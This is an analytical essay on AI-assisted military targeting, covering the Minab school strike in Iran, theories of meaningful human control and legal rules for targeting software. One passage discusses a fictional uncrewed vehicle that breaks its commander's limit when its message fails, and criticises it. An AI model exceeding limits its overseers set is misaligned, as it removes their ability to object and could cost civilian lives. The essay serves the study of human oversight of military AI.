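In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, argues that the casualty limit in Gaza mattered more than the algorithm. He compares an army that blames its software to one that picks targets by rolling dice and then blames the dice. He considers the decision to tolerate large numbers of civilian deaths the biggest problem.

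A hypothetical example shows why he may be right. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on men its software has marked. One in ten is the wrong man, and each strike also kills two bystanders on average. The strikes kill 100 wrongly marked men and 2,000 bystanders, or 2,100 civilians in all. A perfect reviewer who stopped all 100 mistaken strikes would save 300 people, the 100 men and 200 bystanders. A stricter limit that halved the average number of bystanders killed would save 1,000, even if the software made the same mistakes.

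The two causes can also reinforce each other. Without the software, staff might have run out of names before using a permissive limit very often. With 37,000 names, the limit applies to far more strikes. Marcus's argument is therefore a good reason to hold commanders responsible, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect on how many people died.

Outsiders can't tell whether 20 seconds was typical or the habit of a few officers, how long the practice lasted, or what other checks came before and after it. They also don't know how many strikes were based on a score alone. The testimony is detailed and partly consistent with the later reporting on casualty limits, but it comes from anonymous sources, and the military disputes it.

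### The campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Manson told Hendrix that the US military was using Maven on a larger scale than in any previous combat. She reported that staff used both its computer vision and language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Central Command, which ran the campaign, did not name the software but said AI had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds.

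The more than 1,000 targets of the first day included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175. The Los Angeles Times article is the fullest public account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry and relies on unnamed officials who took part in it.

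They described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the database used in targeting.

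Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. Work on such lists used to take hours, but much of it now took minutes. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally take part in the process that follows. If they all relied on the same database entry, their separate approvals added little protection.

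Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. Reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings and assessed who was likely to be there, though the officials could not say whether this would have been enough.

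### Did an AI output cause the Minab strike?

No public evidence shows that software decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The false description of the site was also older than Maven's role in the campaign, and people had entered it in the database and failed to correct it.

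Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because analysts had mistaken its location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the error didn't show that the embassy had moved to that site several years earlier. Staff working without AI in 2026 could have attacked the school for much the same reason.

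Maven still appears to have mattered in two ways. First, the site became a recommended target while in Maven. The officials' description does not make clear whether an algorithm ranked it highly or staff selected it using Maven's tools. If an algorithm did, an AI output was part of the chain that led to the strike, although the error in that output came from the data.

Maven also contributed through what people expected of it. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and thought it would flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they thought so. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because a tool can work as its contract describes while its users count on it for something else.

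This is an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. Staff apparently took the lack of an alert to mean that someone or something had checked the entry. An analyst who knew that Maven never checked the age of its sources would have had more reason to open a recent satellite picture than one who believed it did.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some. The fix is sensible, but it gives staff more reason to trust a target when no alert appears, and it can check only the records it has access to. It could not have found the 2019 analyst's note unless someone had also connected the two systems.

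The evidence for this is fairly detailed but not official. By early March, a preliminary review had found that the United States was probably responsible. Officials say the full inquiry has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon has not released it and says it is still investigating the incident. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

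In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, which the legal duty of precaution requires, and that this failure went "beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another at Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. The finding is not binding, and it concerns what the attackers should have verified, whichever software they used.

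### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Minab was also part of the background to a congressional hearing on AI in targeting on 16 September. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were concerned that the process could move too fast for people to confirm that the system had identified a target correctly.

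The Pentagon has declined to comment on Minab while its investigation continues. Its general public position, stated by Cooper, is that people make the final decision. That doesn't answer the witnesses' objection, which did not rest on a claim that machines were firing the missiles. At Minab people had the final authority and used it to approve an attack on a school, so the useful question is what information they had and how long they spent reviewing it.

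Supporters of the software reasonably reply that a campaign that struck about 13,000 targets will include terrible mistakes, and that one of them doesn't show that AI made mistakes more common. If Minab were the only misidentified site, the error rate would be extremely low by the standards of past wars. But the Pentagon has not published how many targets were misidentified, so neither supporters nor critics can calculate the rate.

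### The records that nobody has published

None of the armed forces in these cases has published logs showing what the software recommended, how long people reviewed each recommendation, and how often they overrode it. Without such logs, nobody outside those forces can measure whether human oversight prevented any harm. Much of the work already takes place on screens, so the software could record most of it automatically. The table uses Minab to show what outsiders could learn from different log entries.

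| Entry in the log | What it would show at Minab |
|---|---|
| Origin and rank of the recommendation | Whether an algorithm or a person put the site on the list for the first day |
| Age and source of each fact | Whether reviewers could see that the site's classification was years out of date |
| Material each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked at a recent satellite image |
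| Approvals, rejections and reasons | Whether anyone raised a doubt, and who dismissed it |
| Result of the strike | How the error compares with those at other targets |

The numbers of overrides and approvals mean little unless someone also establishes which recommendations were wrong. Rejected recommendations are particularly hard to judge because there is no strike to investigate. Staff would have to check a sample of them later against new images to find out how often the software had been right.

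For Somalia, the most valuable entry would be whether Maven had supported each strike. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, though they would still have to allow for commanders using it on harder targets. They would also need more cases. A standard statistical calculation shows that they would need nearly 700 strikes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five. Airwars has 217 strikes in total for the four years.

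The Iran campaign was easily large enough for such a study, provided that the military also investigated what each strike had done to civilians. Governments have a fair reason not to publish full logs, since an enemy could learn from them which disguises fool the software. That reason is weaker for summary figures, such as the median review time, the share of recommendations that people rejected and the number of strikes that hit the wrong target. Oladipo reports, however, that US Africa Command has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates for its air campaign in Somalia while it settles a new policy. The campaign reached 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term.

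## What meaningful human control requires in a networked system

Complete logs could show that a major looked at a strike request for three minutes before approving it, but not whether she controlled the strike, because that depends on what control means. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers disagree about that, partly because they look at different parts of the process.

The truck near the village can serve as a common test. Assume that three people the major has never met shaped the request before it reached her. A software engineer set the confidence threshold at 0.6, so the truck's score of 0.87 passed easily. A data manager chose the program's training images, which included hundreds of rocket launchers but no drilling rigs. After a night of rocket fire, a staff officer raised the value of launchers from 10 to 12, which moved the truck up the queue. The major sees nothing wrong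 and approves the request. The rockets destroy a well-drilling rig and kill two workers.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin by observing that a person can be in the loop without being in control. She may push a button by reflex when a light goes on, influence one part of the process when another matters more, or misjudge what the machine can do.

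One account of meaningful human control is based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that he ought to help an injured stranger in the street and still be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Ownership means that people answer for the methods they choose, so someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

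Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both ideas to systems of people and machines. Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. To test this, they ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. Their example is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but had only learned that photographs of wolves tend to have snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking wolves.

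Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The strike on the rig fails the tracking test. The major wants to destroy launchers and spare everything else, but the program gives a folded drilling mast the same label as a launcher, so the request would have looked the same to her whichever one was there. The result would be less clear if the program rarely made this mistake, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for a reasonable level of reliability, which people have to set for each purpose. They also accept that people may disagree about which moral reasons count.

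Tracing also fails, in a way Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipated. They describe programmers who know a machine's limits but assume commanders will handle the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. In the truck case, the data manager knows the program has never seen a drilling rig, and the major knows she will answer for the strike, but no one person knows both things. They call this a responsibility gap.

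The gap doesn't excuse everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare operators to airline pilots, who have a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility moves back to those people if they have failed. The major could have asked before her shift which vehicles the program confuses with launchers. If nobody could have told her, more of the responsibility falls on the designers, who have a duty to make such questions answerable.

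Meeting both conditions would not make a strike right. A commander might know that the program can't recognise drilling rigs and use it anyway because she wants quick results. The system would then serve her reasons, and she would plainly be to blame for the deaths.

### One person's decision or a whole process

Other writers disagree about whether control needs a person at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, wants a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, as the major did. But *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes an earlier passage in which Asaro also asks that the operator have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. The major's information was poor, so she meets the first requirement but not this fuller one.

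Mark Roorda takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that commanders can keep control without anyone approving the attack itself if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that procedures are enough. A general could follow a procedure that requires her to consider a weapon's accuracy, the security of its software and the training of its crew without understanding any of them.

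The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that, in practice, people exercise control through the whole military process. In an ordinary air operation, a pilot who drops a guided bomb on planned coordinates may know little about the target beyond what planners, analysts and lawyers have told him. If this means he lacks control, then so do many pilots in strikes that involve no AI. In her view, the useful question is how these people together direct the use of force.

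By that standard, the major's narrow role is not a defect in itself, because large organisations work by dividing labour. Control depends on whether the targeting process covered the threshold, the images and the ranking. If a commander reviewed all three while planning the operation, there was human control, though it worked badly, and the commander shares responsibility with the people who did the work. If the engineer simply left the threshold at its default value, a decision about who might die was made outside the targeting process.

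Ekelhof's account describes headquarters more realistically than any test of a single operator does, but it is weak at assigning responsibility when something goes wrong. If four people each held a quarter of the control, each could truthfully say that the other three held most of it. Criminal courts usually need an individual who had knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently, and in the truck case they might not find one.

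### Control in name only

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts were more critical in a 2021 study of air-defence systems. They argued that decades of automation had left operators with a small but impossibly difficult role, since crews had to catch a machine's rare mistakes within seconds. In their view, meaningful control needs an operator who understands how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understands the situation outside, and can examine the machine's output instead of trusting it. The major doesn't understand how the system selects targets or where it is weak, and she only partly understands the situation outside. She can therefore hardly examine the output, so her control is nominal.

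Boardman and McNeish explain in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that diplomats use the term "nominal human control" when a military includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy. That person may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. The major would be in that position if investigators of the truck strike found only her name on the approval. On Bode and Watts' analysis, the investigators should look instead at the people who designed her job.

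Boardman and McNeish work for the British defence ministry's research laboratory and draw on the work of a NATO study group. Under the group's working description, people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about an effect or prevent an unwanted one. An earlier NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each of which can vary in strength. The table applies these dimensions to the major.

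| Dimension | The major's position |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Good: she can approve, reject or ask for another pass |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Partial: she can stop this strike but can't alter the threshold, the images or the ranking |
| Time | Partial: the drone has eleven minutes of fuel, but other requests are waiting |
| Understanding of the situation | Partial: she knows about the clinic and the earlier rocket fire, but not about the drilling |
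| Understanding of the system | Poor: she doesn't know about this week's two mislabelled rigs |
| Ability to predict the system | Poor: she can't tell which vehicles it will confuse with launchers |

Her choice was timely but poorly informed, so she had some control but probably not enough. The dimensions help identify what to improve, but they don't set a minimum level of control or determine who should answer for the two deaths. Boardman and McNeish treat control as work that continues throughout a system's life, from regulation and purchasing to testing, training and an organisation's willingness to report mistakes.

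NATO released the group's full report on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group treats control as part of a system of people, machines and organisations that needs continuous attention. It lists 17 possible ways to secure control and presents a "holistic bowtie model" of how they interact at levels from individual users to whole societies. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* reports that the group found no universal solution and hopes other researchers will develop the methods further. An army that adopted all 17 would therefore still have to show that its officers catch mistakes.

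One extra line on the major's screen would change several of these verdicts. If she had read there that the program was never trained on drilling rigs and had mislabelled two this week, she would have understood both the fault and her own responsibility, so tracing would succeed. Bode and Watts' conditions would be much closer to being met, and the two worst entries in the table would improve. Asaro's short test and Roorda's would give the same answer, since she made the decision and followed the procedure either way. That is a good reason to prefer the accounts that depend on what people know.

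### Judgment instead of control

US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and avoids the word "control". There is a reasonable case for this wording. Nobody controls an unguided rocket after launch, but firing it may be sound if someone made a good judgment about the target first. "Appropriate" also allows the amount of human involvement to vary, since a crew facing a missile needs a different amount from a staff planning next week's strikes. "Meaningful" is hardly more exact, and Boardman and McNeish report that several governments consider "meaningful human control" too ambiguous for writing policy or law.

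Supporters of "control" reply that judgment sounds passive, since an officer may judge correctly that a strike is wrong but have no means of stopping it. "Appropriate" also sets no lower limit, so an army could decide that 20 seconds per target was appropriate for its circumstances and claim to have met the standard.

Many governments and researchers now mix terms such as "control" and "judgement". The British defence ministry accepts that the level of control will vary but says it is essential that humans can exercise judgement over outcomes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A 2026 toolkit by the AutoPractices Project, from the University of Southern Denmark, uses "agency" in its title, *Strengthening Human Agency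 in the Military Domain*.

In the truck case, "judgment" identifies the fault better than "control" does, because the major could have stopped the strike but did not know enough to see that she should. If the link had failed after she learned about the rig, she would have had sound judgment but no means of acting on it. A standard for networked systems therefore has to cover both judgment and control, and whichever word it uses, it has to state a minimum for information and time.

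### Deciding in advance

People in a networked system may lack a working link or the time to think at the moment of attack. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that they decide beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would authorise a machine to take particular actions under particular future conditions. The commander would first have to work with the system at length in exercises and simulations.

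Simulation lets people change the pace of events. An air-defence system might deal with twelve missiles in 40 seconds, or about three seconds each. If engineers run the simulation at one-sixtieth of real speed, the attack lasts 40 minutes and an officer can spend more than three minutes on each choice. They would speed up the simulation of a slow system, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that the officer doesn't get bored and stop paying attention. Devitt suggests testing swarms at full speed and then showing people the varied results.

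A directive for the truck might allow the software, if the link fails, to call for rockets only against a vehicle that the drone has filmed launching one, and never within 300 metres of a protected site. The rig has launched nothing and the clinic is 180 metres away, so the software could not call for rockets. This approach works well when the link is lost and requires no review at the moment of attack. It may also reduce deference, because the officer thinks about the rule before a machine has shown her an answer. She could still trust the simulation too much, since it contains only the situations that its makers thought of. Nearly all the time this approach takes is spent before the operation.

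Devitt proposes a method but doesn't report testing it. She leaves the specific legal limits to later work and calls it an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough. The comparison with medicine is also seriously flawed. A patient who signs a care directive bears the consequences herself, whereas the drilling crew would bear the consequences of a directive they never signed. If something unexpected happens, a doctor interprets the patient's directive, but a program would have to interpret the commander's.

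Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for a different idea, based on mission command. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to proceed, as a human subordinate would. They argue that constant supervision depends on communication links that an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes the machine useful.

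Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he hears about it. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as an example of disciplined initiative, the independence within limits that armies want from good soldiers.

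The detour was sensible, but the story is an awkward argument for human command because the machine exceeded a limit when nobody could object. Although a slightly longer drive does little harm, the same reasoning could kill patients if a commander forbids strikes within 200 metres of a clinic and a drone without a link calculates that a strike at 180 metres would still serve her intent. The order in the story was also ambiguous, since "notify me with a recommendation" could mean "then wait for my answer". Commanders who delegate to machines would have to mark which limits are preferences and which are prohibitions, and engineers would have to ensure that the software never breaks a prohibition to achieve another goal.

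This approach barely slows decisions, which is its main attraction, but it does little to reduce deference. A commander who learns of a decision after the machine has carried it out has strong reason to endorse it. Hepworth and colleagues also say that there is always a chain of human responsibility behind a machine's deployment. The truck case had such a chain, but none of the four people in it understood enough to prevent the strike.

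### Checks throughout a system's life

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) write that as machines become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it harder to say who decided what. They want people to keep checking such a system against conditions outside it. Shortly afterwards, they argued that final approval comes too late.

They also warn that staff may assess the results of an attack with the same data systems that supported the decision. In the truck case, the program that mislabelled the rig might detect a burnt vehicle with a mast and record a destroyed launcher. The commander would then see the strike as evidence that the software works. Only outside information, such as a report from the village, could correct the record.

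In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano divide autonomy into five levels and give people different work at each. At the advisory level, which fits the major's software, people have to question the assumptions behind a recommendation. Systems that carry out limited tasks under supervision need compulsory reviews and fixed points where people can intervene. At the highest level, people rely on testing before deployment and on limits set in doctrine. Their design includes human checkpoints when events cross a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit.

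Commanders would also adjust autonomy to the mission. High-risk cases would get more human involvement, while urgent ones could get more automation, with safeguards. But the truck is both high-risk, because of the clinic, and urgent, because if it really is a launcher it might fire again or drive away. Annett and Giordano give no rule for such cases, which are common in fighting near civilians.

A compulsory checkpoint also stops the process when the link to the person fails, so it needs a fallback, such as an advance directive. It might reduce deference to the system if reviewers have outside evidence, but otherwise it only adds another step for them to approve. Annett and Giordano report no trial results. They admit that testing a tool can at first take as much time as the tool saves, and that commanders in a hurry will be tempted to skip the testing.

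### A second reviewer and a slower queue

A more modest proposal is for a second person to review each nomination using different evidence, without seeing the first person's answer. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second can catch most of the false targets that the first lets through.

Adding another person is not enough to ensure meaningful human control. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events that the automation failed to report. But the members of each crew worked together, so the experiment did not test the effect of a separate reviewer with separate evidence.

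That kind of review takes a lot of staff time. If the same staff must look at every target twice, they have half as long for each review. Collecting different evidence adds further delay, such as the four minutes needed for a second drone pass. If the link fails, the second reviewer may be out of reach, and two people at the front watching the same video aren't independent. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there. Commanders could reduce this danger by recording the two judgements separately and telling reviewers how often each of them was wrong.

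Limiting the pace of approvals would protect the time reviewers need. Commanders could cap the number of requests each officer may approve in an hour, and the software would hold the rest in the queue. With a minimum of five minutes per approval, an officer could approve at most 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, so approving 1,000 a day would take eleven shifts. The minimum would rule out 20-second reviews like those an Israeli officer described. The cap would be especially useful after a broken link recovers, when hours of delayed requests may arrive at once.

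The cap would obviously slow commanders down, and they would need an exception for incoming missiles, an exception they might be tempted to widen. The cap also doesn't prevent deference, because an officer who trusts the software can wait five minutes without opening the video. Armed forces haven't published error rates with and without such limits, so outsiders have no evidence for choosing five minutes over two or ten.

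### Written reasons and planted mistakes

One way to get the officer to use that time is to require her to write down, before approving a strike, what convinced her and what evidence would have changed her mind. This has some experimental support. In another simulated flight task from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. However, the participants were not running a headquarters at war, and expecting to answer for a decision differs somewhat from writing down reasons for it.

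If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, an officer who handles 100 requests in a day would spend 50 minutes on them. A unit that loses its connection could store the reasons and send them later. The rule must be at least as strict for approvals as for rejections, or it will push officers towards approving. The most likely failure is that officers will write "launcher confirmed" for every request or let a language model write the reasons.

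Written reasons would be more useful earlier in the process. The engineer, the data manager and the staff officer change their settings far less often than the major approves strikes, so each could take ten minutes to write a note without slowing any attack. The engineer could explain why the threshold is 0.6, the data manager could list the common vehicles missing from the training images, and the staff officer could explain why launchers now count for 12. The major could open these notes from her screen. She would have learned that the training images included no drilling rigs, and investigators would know who had chosen each setting. Storing the notes on a local computer would keep them available when the link fails.

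Supervisors could test whether reviewers are really checking by mixing known false nominations into the queue. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. If one request in 50 were a test, reviewers would spend about 2 per cent of their time on tests. Regular tests would also give them mistakes to find, which matters because people become less careful when a machine is almost always right.

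A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted mistakes has a measured rate of 80 per cent, but with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Supervisors would also have to count how many real targets she rejects, or they would reward someone who distrusts everything. And they can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about, so no test will include a drilling rig if nobody in the headquarters has thought of one.

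The strongest objection is that a fake target in a live system could lead to a real attack. Suppose a headquarters sends a test request to a frontline unit, keeps the note marking it as a test on its own server, and then loses the link. The unit might approve the request and fire at whatever is at those coordinates. To prevent this, the mark would have to travel with the request, hidden from the reviewer but readable by the weapon's software, which would block the shot. Armies that can't guarantee this should plant mistakes only in exercises and replays of past shifts. Replays are safer, but reviewers may be more careful if they know that only their score is at stake.

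### Would slower forces lose?

One objection to all these checks is that an army that spends longer on each strike may lose to one that doesn't. The losing army would then be unable to protect either side's civilians, and the winner may be the side that cares less about them. Hepworth and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that direct human control conflicts with the need to decide faster than an enemy. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, a symposium summary, likewise treats the speed and complexity of modern war as the real challenge and fear of "killer robots" as a perceived one.

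The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Planners put the Minab school on a target list before the war began, so spending a few more minutes on that entry would have given Iran no advantage. Even in an urgent case, review may take up only a small part of the total time. If it takes 30 minutes to find and identify a truck, five to review the request and nine for the battery to strike, cutting the review to 20 seconds would shorten the 44-minute sequence by only about a tenth. Better sensors or a closer battery might save more time without making anyone less careful.

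Fast mistakes also hurt military performance. Rockets fired at a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher cannot be used against the real launcher, which can still fire. An enemy who learns what the software confuses with a launcher can park such vehicles in the open so that a fast opponent wastes ammunition on them. Boardman and Butcher, in earlier work that Boardman and McNeish cite, distinguished "meaningful" control, which concerns law and ethics, from "effective" control, which concerns military performance, though many of the same checks serve both.

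Another reply is that if one side removes its checks, the other will feel pressure to follow, and both may end up making more mistakes with no lasting advantage. This supports agreed limits, but they would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they would need access to the enemy's headquarters to find out how long its officers spend on each target.

The objection is strongest in missile defence, where an operator who studies each track may be killed before she finishes. People therefore have to exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and at what a battery may fire automatically. They can also make the machine's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never encounter cyclists. An air force could similarly keep friendly aircraft out of a Patriot battery's zone while the battery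 is in automatic mode. Pilots would have to take longer routes, but the battery would respond to missiles as quickly as before.

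## Which laws and policies apply to targeting and command software

No treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a strike request or obliges an army to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons, but most of the AI in headquarters only makes recommendations, and it can fall outside those rules even when its output largely determines what an army strikes.

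Suppose two armies use the same image-recognition program, and it mislabels the drilling rig near the village as a launcher. The first army has installed the program in a loitering munition, which finds the rig and dives into it. The second runs the program on a server, which sends the label to the major, and she approves a rocket strike after 20 seconds. Either strike kills the same two workers. The first army has used an autonomous weapon, so it needed any special approvals its government requires for one. The second army's lawyers could reasonably conclude that no special rule applied, because the army used a database, a map and an ordinary guided rocket.

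### What the law asks of the person who approves

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the armies of the United States and Israel. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither country has joined the protocol, but both accept that many of its basic rules bind them as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows the major to attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The truck is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The law sets no percentage for this test, so a confidence score of 0.87 doesn't determine whether the truck meets it.

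Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Software can help estimate the harm, but weighing it against the advantage requires judgement. A strike expected to kill two people at the clinic might be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a town, but excessive if the crew has abandoned it with a broken axle. A low estimate of civilian harm also can't justify a strike on a vehicle that was never a military objective.

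The duty of precaution requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. The major has eleven minutes before the drone must leave, and a second pass would take four minutes, so she would struggle to explain why she didn't ask for one unless rockets were falling at the time. The UN mission's finding about the school at Minab concerned this duty.

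Trabucco and Larsen explain that courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have believed at the time, not by how the attack turned out. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg held that the German general Lothar Rendulic had not committed a crime by destroying property, because he had acted on his own judgement and the information he had. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

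Targeting software complicates this standard because it largely determines what information is available. The major's screen didn't show that the program had mislabelled two rigs that week. The less a screen shows, the easier it is to defend a decision based on it. The law partly addresses this problem because the duty of precaution also covers the planners who chose the settings, and reasonable use of information may include asking for more.

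Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it at once. They also argue that an Israeli commander could not escape responsibility for civilian deaths by saying that Gospel recommended the target, because people in the chain of command authorised each attack. But an officer can have doubts only if someone tells her about the errors. They therefore recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks. If the major had received a note about the two rigs, a court could have expected her to check much more.

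Better tools may also raise the legal standard. If software can fetch a new satellite image of every target in ten seconds, checking the image becomes feasible, and a commander will find it hard to justify not doing so. Trabucco and Larsen expect a growing demand for certainty in targeting. They fear that this demand could make some commanders too cautious, with lawyers repeating other people's work, and lead other commanders to trust the software too much.

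### Does recommending software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a new rocket might ask whether it is accurate enough to hit a barracks without hitting the houses next door. States disagree on whether a program that recommends targets needs such a review.

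Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher whose 2021 paper Trabucco and Larsen discuss, argues that some of these programs do, and she proposes four criteria. The table applies them to the software that labelled and ranked the truck and to Order Desk, the Ukrainian module that tracks supplies.

| Klonowska's criterion | The truck software | Order Desk |
|---|---|---|
| It could make it harder for a state to obey humanitarian law | Yes: it can label a civilian vehicle a launcher | Hardly |
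| It is integral to military decisions | Yes: the major sees only what it forwards | Yes, but decisions about supplies |
| It gives commanders something to act on instead of just presenting information | Yes: a target, a weapon and a place in the queue | Partly: it shows which deliveries are late |
| Its users intend it to contribute to harm, directly or indirectly, and it can | Yes, through the rockets | Only remotely |

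Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks the testing armed forces already do when they buy software, and that this testing could address many of her concerns. They suggest armed forces could add a legal review designed for AI that isn't a weapon. They concede that software may get less scrutiny under humanitarian law if it skips a formal weapons review, and that governments keep much of the buying process secret.

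Klonowska's argument seems stronger for software like the major's. A purchasing test usually checks whether a product meets its specification, and a program that finds 95 per cent of launchers could pass easily if the test images contained no drilling rigs. A lawyer reviewing it under Article 36 ought to ask which civilian vehicles look like launchers and where the army plans to use the program. Her criteria are less useful for deciding which products don't need review. Shared maps and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and an army that reviewed every such product as a weapon would have little time to review the risky ones.

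Frequent updates also complicate reviews. The US Army plans to deliver new versions of its command software continuously, so the version reviewed in January may no longer be in use by June. Reviewers would have to decide in advance which changes, such as new training images or a lower threshold, require another review.

### The American directive

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari 2026). Its central requirement is that a weapon system's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

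The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Since the defense authorization act for 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they attack only targets "that have been selected by a human operator", and they include "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch. Under the directive, software may find, identify and rank possible targets for these weapons, provided that the operator keeps control over which ones are selected.

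The major's rockets would almost certainly count as semi-autonomous, because she approved the truck as a target. It is less clear whether she selected it, since the program had sorted through the drone's footage, discarded nearly all of it and shown her one truck with a weapon already assigned to it. An officer would satisfy the definition whether she spent an hour comparing the evidence or clicked "accept" without reading it. The requirement for appropriate judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but a server in a headquarters isn't obviously part of a weapon system.

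### Broader commitments with less force

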